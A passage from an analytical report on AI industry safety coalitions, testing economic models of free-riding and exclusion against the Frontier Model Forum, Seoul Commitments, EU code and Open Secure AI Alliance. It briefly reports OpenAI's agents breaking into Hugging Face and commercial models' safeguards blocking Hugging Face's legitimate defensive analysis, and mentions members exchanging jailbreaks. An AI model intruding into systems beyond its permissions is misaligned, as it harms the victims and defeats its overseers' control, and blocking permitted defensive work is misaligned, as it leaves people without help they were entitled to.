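The Forum has relaxed its first requirement, on capability, since 2023. The founders wanted companies that "develop and deploy" frontier models, but a company must now provide evidence only that it can develop them or deploy them at scale. The definition of a frontier model is also easier to meet. The Forum's *Our mission* page now defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be most of a year behind the leader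 and still qualify. The Forum says it chose this wider definition to bring in more companies that could contribute.

The second requirement is a record of safety work that includes public guidelines on risk, a review process and support for research. A review process qualifies if it "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, even if it has never delayed one. The research must include third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, but the rule sets no minimum amount.

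The companies from the White House event had already promised most of this when they agreed to let outsiders test their models, report publicly on what the models could do, and support research on social risks. The second requirement was therefore shallow for them, though a company that had made no earlier promises would have had more to do.

The third requirement is to take part in the Forum's workshops and to support it financially for at least three years. The tax return shows membership dues of $2,000,000 for the first year, when the Forum had four members until late May. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If all members pay the same, dues of $500,000 a year would fit both totals. At the end of June 2024 the Forum was still owed $500,000, which looks like one member's unpaid dues.

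Three years of membership would then cost $1.5 million, and employees would also spend time at the workshops. Both are very small commitments for companies that can afford to train a frontier model. The Forum spent only $1.03 million in its first year, so it didn't need all of the money at first. The dues are unlikely to keep out a developer that is seriously interested in joining.

The Forum's membership page lists an email address for interested companies, but not who votes on their applications. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the tax return, and members' representatives make up the board that oversees the Forum. The members therefore almost certainly decide who joins, which makes the Forum a closed-membership organisation. Its admission criteria are published, but criteria such as "a proven commitment to AI safety and security" leave the members plenty of room for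 judgement.

### Amazon and Meta join

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. When the Forum announced their entry, it said they had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. The wording suited Amazon, which sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business but did not release its own more capable Nova models until that December. Meta had just released Llama 3 and was training a much larger version.

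Meta's and Amazon's statements were about public benefits. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, mentioned an "open AI ecosystem" and sharing best practices to keep Meta's products safe. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, said that Amazon would work with others in the industry on "the science, standards, and best practices" of AI safety. Neither mentioned confidential warnings from other members, and the members did not sign a formal agreement to exchange such warnings until ten months later.

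The AI summit in Seoul opened the next day. Amazon and Meta were among the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments there, according to *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024). The two announcements were probably coordinated, if only for publicity. The timing also made it easier to join the Forum, because a company about to promise several governments that it would publish a safety framework gave up little by accepting similar terms from an industry body.

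By this time a free-rider would have had little reason to join, because anyone could read the Forum's public papers and it had published only two briefs. But each member got a director and a part in writing the guidance that other companies, and perhaps regulators, would later use. The exclusion model includes benefits of this kind. The Forum had also promised from the start to build a private channel for information about risks, and Amazon and Meta may have joined expecting to use it.

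### Membership since May 2024

The same six companies were still members two years later. Meserole, the Forum's director, named all six in his testimony to Congress on 4 June 2026. The Forum's list of news and publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no announcement of another company joining or of any member leaving.

The Forum's most recent large publication, released in November 2026, is a method for rating jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supporting statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. Meta may simply not have supplied one, so the omission doesn't show that it has left the Forum.

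The lack of departures is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because members must commit for three years. If that rule applied to the founders from the start, they could not leave until July 2026. Amazon and Meta would have to wait until May 2027.

The lack of new members is harder to explain. More companies qualify under the Forum's definition of a frontier model than under the founders' definition, dues are low, and members have since gained a private channel. If membership were open and all the firms were alike, Yi's result for the exclusion model would predict that every firm joins. Either some eligible companies do not want to join, or the existing members do not want to admit them.

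### What everybody can use and what only members can

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, all free to read. They cover topics such as how to decide when a model's knowledge of biology has become dangerous, how to protect AI agents from attack, and how to arrange an outside assessment. All but two of the briefs came out after Amazon and Meta joined. The larger membership may have led to more publications, as the free-riding model assumes, but the Forum had also only just begun to hire staff when the two companies joined.

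The jailbreak rating method is public too. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could do, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. Developers outside the Forum can use the method to decide which problem to fix first, and anyone may comment on it until 21 December 2026. But the Forum's members wrote the first version and will help review the comments, so they will have shaped the method if it becomes the industry's standard.

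The four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for research outside the companies. According to the annual report, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. Amazon and Meta do not appear among the contributors. As members, they can claim some credit for a fund that others paid for, so there may be a little free-riding inside the Forum as well as outside it.

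One grant paid for work on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers may use it, even if they have no connection with the Forum. A similar set of about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria will stay unpublished until its developers have reviewed whether publication would be a risk. Both restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, and neither gives members an advantage over another developer with a safety team.

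The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 does give them one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* states that the sharing is "restricted to FMF member firms". The Forum had spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what rivals could safely share. Competition law was one reason for caution, since competitors that exchange confidential information can easily attract antitrust scrutiny. In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows.

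In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. They had also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test sets for biology and computer security prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. The report did not include the number of exchanges or the names of the members that supplied the information.

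Because the agreement is voluntary, a member may read what the others send and contribute nothing. The Forum has made the information a club good, but members still have an incentive to free-ride. They may share anyway if they expect the others to share in return, and with only six members, it should be fairly easy to notice who never does.

The members may not use the channel equally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies, according to a summary of press reports from April 2026. The same three are planning the new standards body. In the exclusion model, some members of a large group can do better by regrouping without the others. These three may have begun to cooperate more closely with each other while remaining in the Forum.

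### Which model fits the Forum?

The Forum's closed entry and private channel fit the exclusion model if missing the members' warnings makes an outsider's products less secure or slower to release. But Finus and Rundshagen showed that closed entry is also compatible with the free-riding model, and the Forum has good reason to screen anyone who will see working jailbreaks.

The public reports and the plan to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum both fit the free-riding model. In Bloch's model, members have no reason to share the benefits of membership with outsiders, but they would have one if they feared an accident at a rival company. Meserole called the agreement a "side agreement", so the Forum could presumably extend it to other companies without admitting them as members.

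The low dues are weak evidence for choosing between the models. A coalition that has to persuade free-riders to join should have low dues, as the Forum does, but one that outsiders are eager to join could charge much more than $500,000 a year. If the members were selling access to something valuable, one might expect the Forum to have raised its dues in the year they signed the sharing agreement, but its revenue shows no sign of this. However, the Forum is a non-profit and may not be trying to sell anything.

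The Forum has six members, although the free-riding model predicts at most three. The entry rules and dues suggest that membership requires too little for that limit to apply, at least for companies that had already made similar promises to the White House and were about to make more in Seoul. Private benefits are another possible explanation, but all six members had joined before the formal sharing agreement existed. If membership does require too little for the limit to apply, most eligible companies should have joined, and whether they have depends on which companies count as eligible.

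### Pools of eight, twelve and twenty

The smallest reasonable pool in late 2026 has eight companies: the Forum's six members plus xAI and Nvidia, the two other signatories of the White House accord. Adding four foreign developers that are less than a year behind the leaders brings the pool to about twelve. The largest pool is the 20 signatories of the Seoul Commitments, but some of them would probably fail the Forum's capability test.

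The exclusion model predicts a group of about three quarters of the pool if the outsiders form a group of their own. If they stay separate, the same formula gives a best size of (n + 2)/2 in a pool of n firms, or a little over half. A newcomer that leaves a rival group weakens its former partners, which partly makes up for the stronger competition it brings. Without that benefit, the insiders have less reason to admit a firm that had no partners.

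| Eligible pool | Share in the Forum | Best size if outsiders form a group | Best size if outsiders stay separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 50% | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 30% | 15 | 11 |

In a pool of eight companies, six members is either the best size or one more than the best. Six is also most of the pool, as the free-riding model predicts for an agreement that requires little of its members. The Forum's size fits both models, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

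If the pool is twelve companies, whether the Forum's size fits the exclusion model depends on what the other six do. If they stay separate, six insiders score 36 on the scale used earlier for Bloch's model, almost as high as the 37 for seven. If they form a group, six insiders score only 6, while nine would score 27. The Chinese companies that signed the AIIA Commitments might count as such a group, and in that case the Forum is much too small for the exclusion model. Six of twelve is also rather few under the free-riding model for an agreement that takes little effort to keep.

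With twenty potential members, a coalition of six fits neither model. Six is too many for a coalition with demanding commitments and too few for one with undemanding ones. It is also about half the number that insiders would prefer in an exclusive group.

The pool of eight is probably the closest to the set of companies that could join. The Forum's criteria do not mention nationality, but a Chinese developer could hardly expect American rivals to share their security weaknesses with it when Meserole was telling Congress that "foreign rivals" could copy American models to speed up their own progress. It would be wrong to count such companies as free-riders, because they probably could not join if they tried. Of the eight, only xAI and Nvidia are outside the Forum, and whether either ever applied is better evidence than the Forum's size.

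## Firms outside the Forum and what they did instead

There is no public record that xAI, Nvidia, Apple, Cohere, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese developer applied to join the Forum, declined an invitation or was refused, and none of these companies has publicly explained its absence. This is a serious gap, because the two models differ mainly in whether outsiders chose to stay out or the members kept them out.

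Whether a company joined other agreements is indirect evidence of why it stayed out of the Forum. A company that wanted only to avoid the cost of safety work would probably stay out of the other agreements too. If it joined several of them, it more likely stayed out of the Forum because of something about the Forum itself, such as the entry rules or the other members.

### xAI

xAI was two weeks old when the four founders announced the Forum, and it had not yet released a model. Capability stopped being an obstacle by July 2025 at the latest, when xAI released Grok 4, one of the strongest models then available.

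xAI's safety record is a more likely obstacle to membership. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers normally publish with a new model. xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. According to the website of the advocacy group Encode, former OpenAI employees later warned investors in SpaceX, which had bought xAI, about "unpriced risks" at the AI company. The Forum's members could have cited this record to refuse xAI, but xAI has published a safety framework, so it has at least the public guidelines that the Forum requires.

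Personal conflict may also be keeping xAI out of the Forum. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it, and sued it in 2024, so either side might have preferred not to share a board. Yet after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he proposed that rival laboratories review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort. Fortune noted that this would build on existing cooperation through the Forum. Such reviews would probably show competitors more of xAI's work than a few workshops would, so a desire for secrecy is unlikely to be keeping xAI out.

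xAI has also accepted some government involvement. It signed an agreement to work with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that tests advanced models, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

### Nvidia

Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but it also trains models and lets anyone download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whether these models are close enough to the frontier to qualify it for the Forum is debatable. Nvidia has published a risk assessment for frontier AI, which the Forum includes in its list of safety frameworks.

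Most of the Forum's members have worked with Nvidia elsewhere. In July 2024 Nvidia helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, which develops free guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Neowin's *Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and others form Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, all the Forum's members except Meta, among the other founding sponsors. If these companies kept Nvidia out of the Forum, it was not because they objected to working with it on security.

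Nvidia's business may explain why it stayed out. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that a chipmaker benefits from every additional model that needs chips, and Nvidia sells to developers both inside and outside the Forum. It may have seen little advantage in joining a body that could recommend delaying releases. If so, Nvidia declined to join because of its business interests, not to save $500,000 a year.

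### Apple, Mistral and Cohere

Apple has been absent from the Forum since the start, and PhoneArena's *Apple stays still as Google, Microsoft commit to control AI* remarked on this at the launch. Apple trains models for its own devices, but those models have not been near the frontier. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. It might still qualify as a company that deploys frontier models at scale.

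Mistral's models are closer to the frontier than Apple's, but Mistral may not have met the Forum's requirement that applicants have public guidelines on severe risks. The Forum's list of published safety frameworks covers twelve companies and does not include Mistral.

Cohere's framework is on the list, and the company was a founding sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI, but it builds models for business customers and has rarely competed with the leaders on capability. Gomez's complaint about a cartel is the closest any of these companies has come to alleging exclusion, but Cohere could object to its rivals writing the rules without ever having applied to the Forum.

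### Chinese developers

The Forum's members are using it partly to defend themselves against Chinese developers. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that it was exchanging information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, which means copying a model by using its answers. OpenAI also referred to its earlier memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' capabilities. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs those laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year.

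OpenAI used "free-riding" in a different sense from the economists. DeepSeek allegedly free-rode on an expensive product, whereas a free-rider in the economists' model benefits from other companies' safety work. The members' cooperation makes copying harder, which hurts any company that relies on copying. Outsiders are also hurt in the exclusion model, but there the harm comes from the members' lower costs.

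Chinese developers have made safety promises outside the Forum. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul Commitments, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledge in December 2024.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a better test of willingness to sign, because any company that provides general-purpose models may sign it. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

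The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Mistral, Cohere and five of the Forum's six members. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Nvidia, Apple and the Chinese developers are not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The list has become slightly shorter. It had 26 companies in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The turnover was among smaller companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were on the first list and are still there.

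xAI explained itself in this case. It supported the safety provisions but called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Meta's objection was broader. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the act required.

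Six of the eight companies in the pool used earlier for the Forum have accepted the safety chapter. Six have also joined the Forum, but that group includes Meta instead of xAI. If Forum membership were a good measure of willingness to accept safety duties, we would expect Meta to have signed and xAI to have refused.

Meta has refused some agreements, but in the summer of 2026 it accepted a separate European code on labelling content made with AI, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

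### What the EU can offer that the Forum cannot

Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

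A company that does not sign must still obey the law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance "through other means". This removes most of the incentive to free-ride. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains by leaving the full coalition only because it can then cut its own safety effort. If a law required the same effort from every firm, a firm that left would still have to make that effort and would only need to find another way to prove it.

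The act is inexact enough that a company can still hope to satisfy it with less effort than the code requires. Kaplan's complaint that the code went beyond the act suggests that Meta saw this difference. The Trump administration did not regard the code as truly voluntary and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, although both had signed the whole code.

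No law requires companies to join the Forum, so a company that stays out does not have to justify itself to a regulator. It may therefore reasonably sign the code without joining the Forum.

### Was the AI Alliance a second group?

In Bloch's model, firms left out of the main group form one of their own. The first candidate for such a group was the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations in December 2023, four months after the Forum began.

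Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research laboratory, complained that discussion of AI had focused on "a very small number of institutions". When asked which ones, he implied that the answer was obvious but did not name them.

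None of the Forum's four founders joined the AI Alliance, and neither did most of the companies the Forum had left out. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that Nvidia, Inflection, Cohere and Amazon were missing, and the founding list does not include xAI, Apple or Mistral. Meta was the only developer in the alliance with a serious claim to be near the frontier. Many of the alliance's other founders were universities and research bodies, such as Yale, CERN and NASA, which do not compete with OpenAI for customers.

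Meta then joined the Forum in May 2024 without leaving the alliance, which still lists it as a member. In Bloch's model, a firm belongs to one group at a time, and moving to the larger group hurts its former partners. There is no sign that Meta's partners were harmed or objected.

Safety was one of the AI Alliance's aims from the beginning. At its launch, it promised a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools, as well as open models, software for AI chips, training and public education. One of its first two working groups dealt with safety tools and the other with policy advocacy. The alliance has since created a trade association whose dues fund campaigns for open-source AI. The association warns on its website that regulation could block open-source models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded".

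The Forum does not lobby, so it does a different job from the AI Alliance. The alliance also restricts entry. According to its *Join our community* page, organisations can join the alliance itself only by invitation, though its trade association accepts applications. Even so, the two alliance bodies have more than 200 members between them.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The second candidate, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is a better match. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 to develop free tools for protecting software and AI agents from attack. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Mistral, Cohere and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) among the partners. Of the five companies discussed individually above, all but Apple now belong to the alliance.

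The launch followed the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so their safeguards blocked the work. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, to examine more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The partners argue that defenders need models they can run and modify themselves. Their best example involves a Chinese model, but no Chinese model developer is among the partners.

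The Linux Foundation hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance, and anyone in industry, research or government may apply to join through an online form. About two dozen organisations founded the alliance. Eight days later it had more than 120 members, including Visa and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Since entry is open, they probably chose to stay out. It is unclear whether the companies missing from the Forum also did so by choice.

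However, Amazon and Microsoft belong to both bodies. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon contributed software for controlling what an agent may do. Both sell computing power to companies that run open and closed models, so they have a commercial interest in both kinds. In Bloch's model, excluded firms would be unlikely to share their work with two of the insiders, or to publish it where the other insiders could use it.

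The alliance also asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A few days before the launch, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign. The Forum's members are therefore divided on open models, and some of them agree with firms outside the Forum.

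One of the alliance's projects, a proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), does resemble the Forum's private channel. Organisations would report incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected, and turn repeated failures into recommendations. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

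SAFE would reach companies that the Forum's agreement cannot. Hugging Face was the victim of a frontier model but may not qualify for the Forum, so it would have no right to a warning that the six members shared among themselves. With more than 120 organisations in SAFE, though, it would be hard to notice which ones never report anything. Companies may also hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to so many members.

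If SAFE begins work, the alliance will be partly a safety coalition. For now, both alliances mainly promote open models, and neither is the rival that Bloch's model predicts.

### Do outsiders stay out of everything?

Nvidia and Cohere also signed a version of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The record below of firms outside the Forum includes these signatures.

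| Company | White House commitments | Seoul Commitments | EU code | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese developers | No | Some | No | No |

Every company in the table has signed at least one commitment, and Cohere has signed them all. Apple comes closest to abstaining, but it is also the least involved in frontier development. A general reluctance to cooperate is therefore probably not why these companies stayed out of the Forum. They may still be free-riding, since a company can sign several shallow promises while avoiding the one body that would examine its safety procedures.

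### What outsiders use and what they miss

At least one non-member relies on the Forum's public work. In its December 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025) listed "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum" among the standards it refers to, giving protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as an example. This fits the free-riding model, but the citation is weak evidence of how much xAI benefits, since xAI cites government and international standards in the same sentence and may have followed none of them closely.

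The Forum and non-members may benefit from each other's work. Half of the twelve frameworks on the Forum's list come from non-members: Cohere, Nvidia, xAI, the Emirati company G42, the American start-up Magic and South Korea's Naver. The Forum can study these when it writes its reports on how to design a framework, and it has invited outside organisations to help improve the guidance. All six companies had promised in the Seoul Commitments to publish a framework, so the Forum probably deserves little credit for their publication.

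The information that outsiders miss is harder to measure, because nobody outside the Forum knows what its members have exchanged. Its value to a company probably depends on how that company releases its models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so a confidential warning about one jailbreak is worth less to a company that publishes its weights. Such a company also has less reason to watch for distillation, since anyone can already download the model.

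This could explain why Nvidia and Mistral, which publish the weights of many of their models, have not joined the Forum. They would resemble the firm in Belleflamme's example that has the least to gain. The explanation does not fit Meta, which joined while it was publishing the weights of its best models.

xAI is in between. It has published the weights of some older models but runs Grok mainly as a service, so it has much the same need as OpenAI for warnings about jailbreaks and copying. It told its partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance that it plans to publish the weights of the Grok line. If it does so for its newest models, it will have less to protect and a weaker reason to join the Forum.

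## The Seoul Commitments: from 16 signatories to 20

xAI and Nvidia never joined the Forum, but both signed the Seoul Commitments, as did all six of the Forum's members. The Commitments therefore cover the whole of the smallest pool used earlier to measure the Forum. No other agreement discussed so far has all eight of those companies.

A full list of signatories is little evidence of safety unless the companies acted on what they signed. Outsiders can check whether they did, because the main promise was to publish a document by a fixed date.

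### Who signed and who was missing

Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. The British government added four more on 7 February 2025, three days before the follow-up summit in Paris.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
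| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral | – |

The Commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and their promises about models apply only to these. Several signatories had no such model. Samsung built models mainly for its own devices, IBM built them for business customers, and Magic was a small start-up working on software that writes code. Inflection had given up on frontier models two months before it signed. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman still welcomed the Commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The company also said there that it hoped to discuss its safety framework in Paris, but it has never published one.

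The most important companies that have not signed are Chinese. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, whose models were at or close to the frontier by January 2025, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

### Governments as recruiters

The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, assembled this coalition, whereas in both economic models the firms form the coalition themselves.

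According to Singer, the organisers of the Commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. So at least some Chinese developers could have joined and did not. Singer does not attribute this to a lack of interest, and many Chinese developers made similar promises at home that December. He does not name the companies the organisers approached, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, for example, was invited.

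A government that hosts a summit benefits from a long and varied list of signatories, and it does not have to carry out their promises itself. So it has little reason to turn a company away, or to insist on terms that would make a well-known company hesitate. This may be why the list includes organisations that were far from the frontier. The companies would also have found it awkward to refuse two governments in public.

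The hosts also sought these commitments before some companies had kept an earlier one. At the Bletchley Park summit six months before, four developers had agreed to let the British AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

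Companies at the summit could also sign a less demanding pledge. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* counts 14 companies that promised to work with governments and one another on AI safety. Six of them did not sign the Commitments, which the paper calls "the agreement on risk thresholds". The six may have wanted to avoid thresholds, or they may not have been building frontier models.

### What a signature required

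AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The company had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. It could then continue developing or releasing the model only if it judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

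As written, this last promise is the deepest in any of the agreements covered so far. A company that kept it might have to abandon a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars while its competitors released theirs.

The signatories also affirmed eight existing practices, which closely match the eight commitments that seven American companies had made to the White House in July 2023. All seven signed in Seoul, so this part added no new commitments for them.

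The signatories pay no dues, have no joint office and face no inspections, and the text contains no penalty for a company that publishes nothing. Each company also sets its own threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how far apart these can be. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's covers malicious uses that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google's gives no figure. A company can therefore make the promise to stop much easier to keep by setting its threshold high.

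Two more clauses loosen the terms. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It may also change its approach later, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories soon after the deadline. It found that ten had not met every part of the promise and gave six of those an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B minus. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarizes the same exercise as finding that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

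The grades depend on one group's judgement of what counts as a good framework. The Midas Project marked Meta down, for example, although Meta had published a framework on time. It is easier to agree on whether a framework exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. The record below is sorted by when each company first published one.

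| Safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had one before signing | Anthropic, Google, Magic, OpenAI |
| First published one after the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised how it already governed its AI work, without a framework for severe risks. Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline and finished it in August 2025, six months late.

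Of the original 16 signatories, ten have published a framework and six have not. The six are probably the ones that received an F in February 2025. If so, no company that missed the deadline altogether has published one since. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, confirms that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

All six of the Forum's members have published a framework, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one. The difference does not show that Forum membership led companies to publish, because the members are also among the richest signatories and the closest to the frontier, and three of them had frameworks before they signed.

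A published framework may still leave out some of what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 documents in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42, contained all three. By that measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the main things they had promised.

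Cohere's framework discusses malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, but it sets no thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous to release. The risks it covers are reasonable concerns for a company that sells models to businesses, but most of them are not the severe risks that the Seoul text was about.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to measure quality. It advocates tighter control of AI, but seven outside experts did the grading. They assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, which they could weight as they saw fit. Seven of the nine developers had signed in Seoul. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B minus, OpenAI a C plus, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C minus and xAI a D.

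Among the other four companies, none of which had published a framework, signing the Commitments made little difference to the panel's grades. Z.ai, a signatory, received the same D minus as Alibaba, which had not signed. Mistral, also a signatory, failed, as did DeepSeek, which had not signed.

### Free-riding from inside

The stability tests described earlier check whether a member would do better by leaving, and they assume that every member does its share. A signatory that publishes nothing doesn't fit that assumption, because it stays on the list while doing no more than an outsider would.

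The ten-firm example shows how attractive this is. In the last column of the table, one member does only an outsider's share of the safety work while the others continue as before.

| Members | Keeps its promise | Leaves openly | Stays but does an outsider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 90.5 |

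A firm does best by staying on the list without contributing, whatever the coalition's size. If it left openly, the others would reduce their effort. Even a coalition of two or three is therefore vulnerable to free-riding unless its members can detect a broken promise and respond to it.

Anyone can see that Mistral has no published framework, but nobody had agreed on how to respond to such a lapse. The British government has not removed any company from its list, and the signatories that published frameworks have no way to exclude those that did not. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had the same weakness in the years that King and Lenox studied.

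Of the eight companies without a framework, Inflection, IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute could argue that they had no frontier model for one to cover, so it would be unfair to call all eight free-riders. That argument is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the world's leading developers. The institute also found that Mistral's leaders regularly play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral may therefore have signed because the French government was about to host the next summit, or because every other large developer was signing.

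Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, praised the Commitments in May 2024. He later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, the only chief executive of the nine graded companies to do so. The panel also credited some of Z.ai's safety research. The company seems to be concerned about the danger but not to have completed the paperwork, perhaps because it looks to Chinese regulators for its obligations.

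### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

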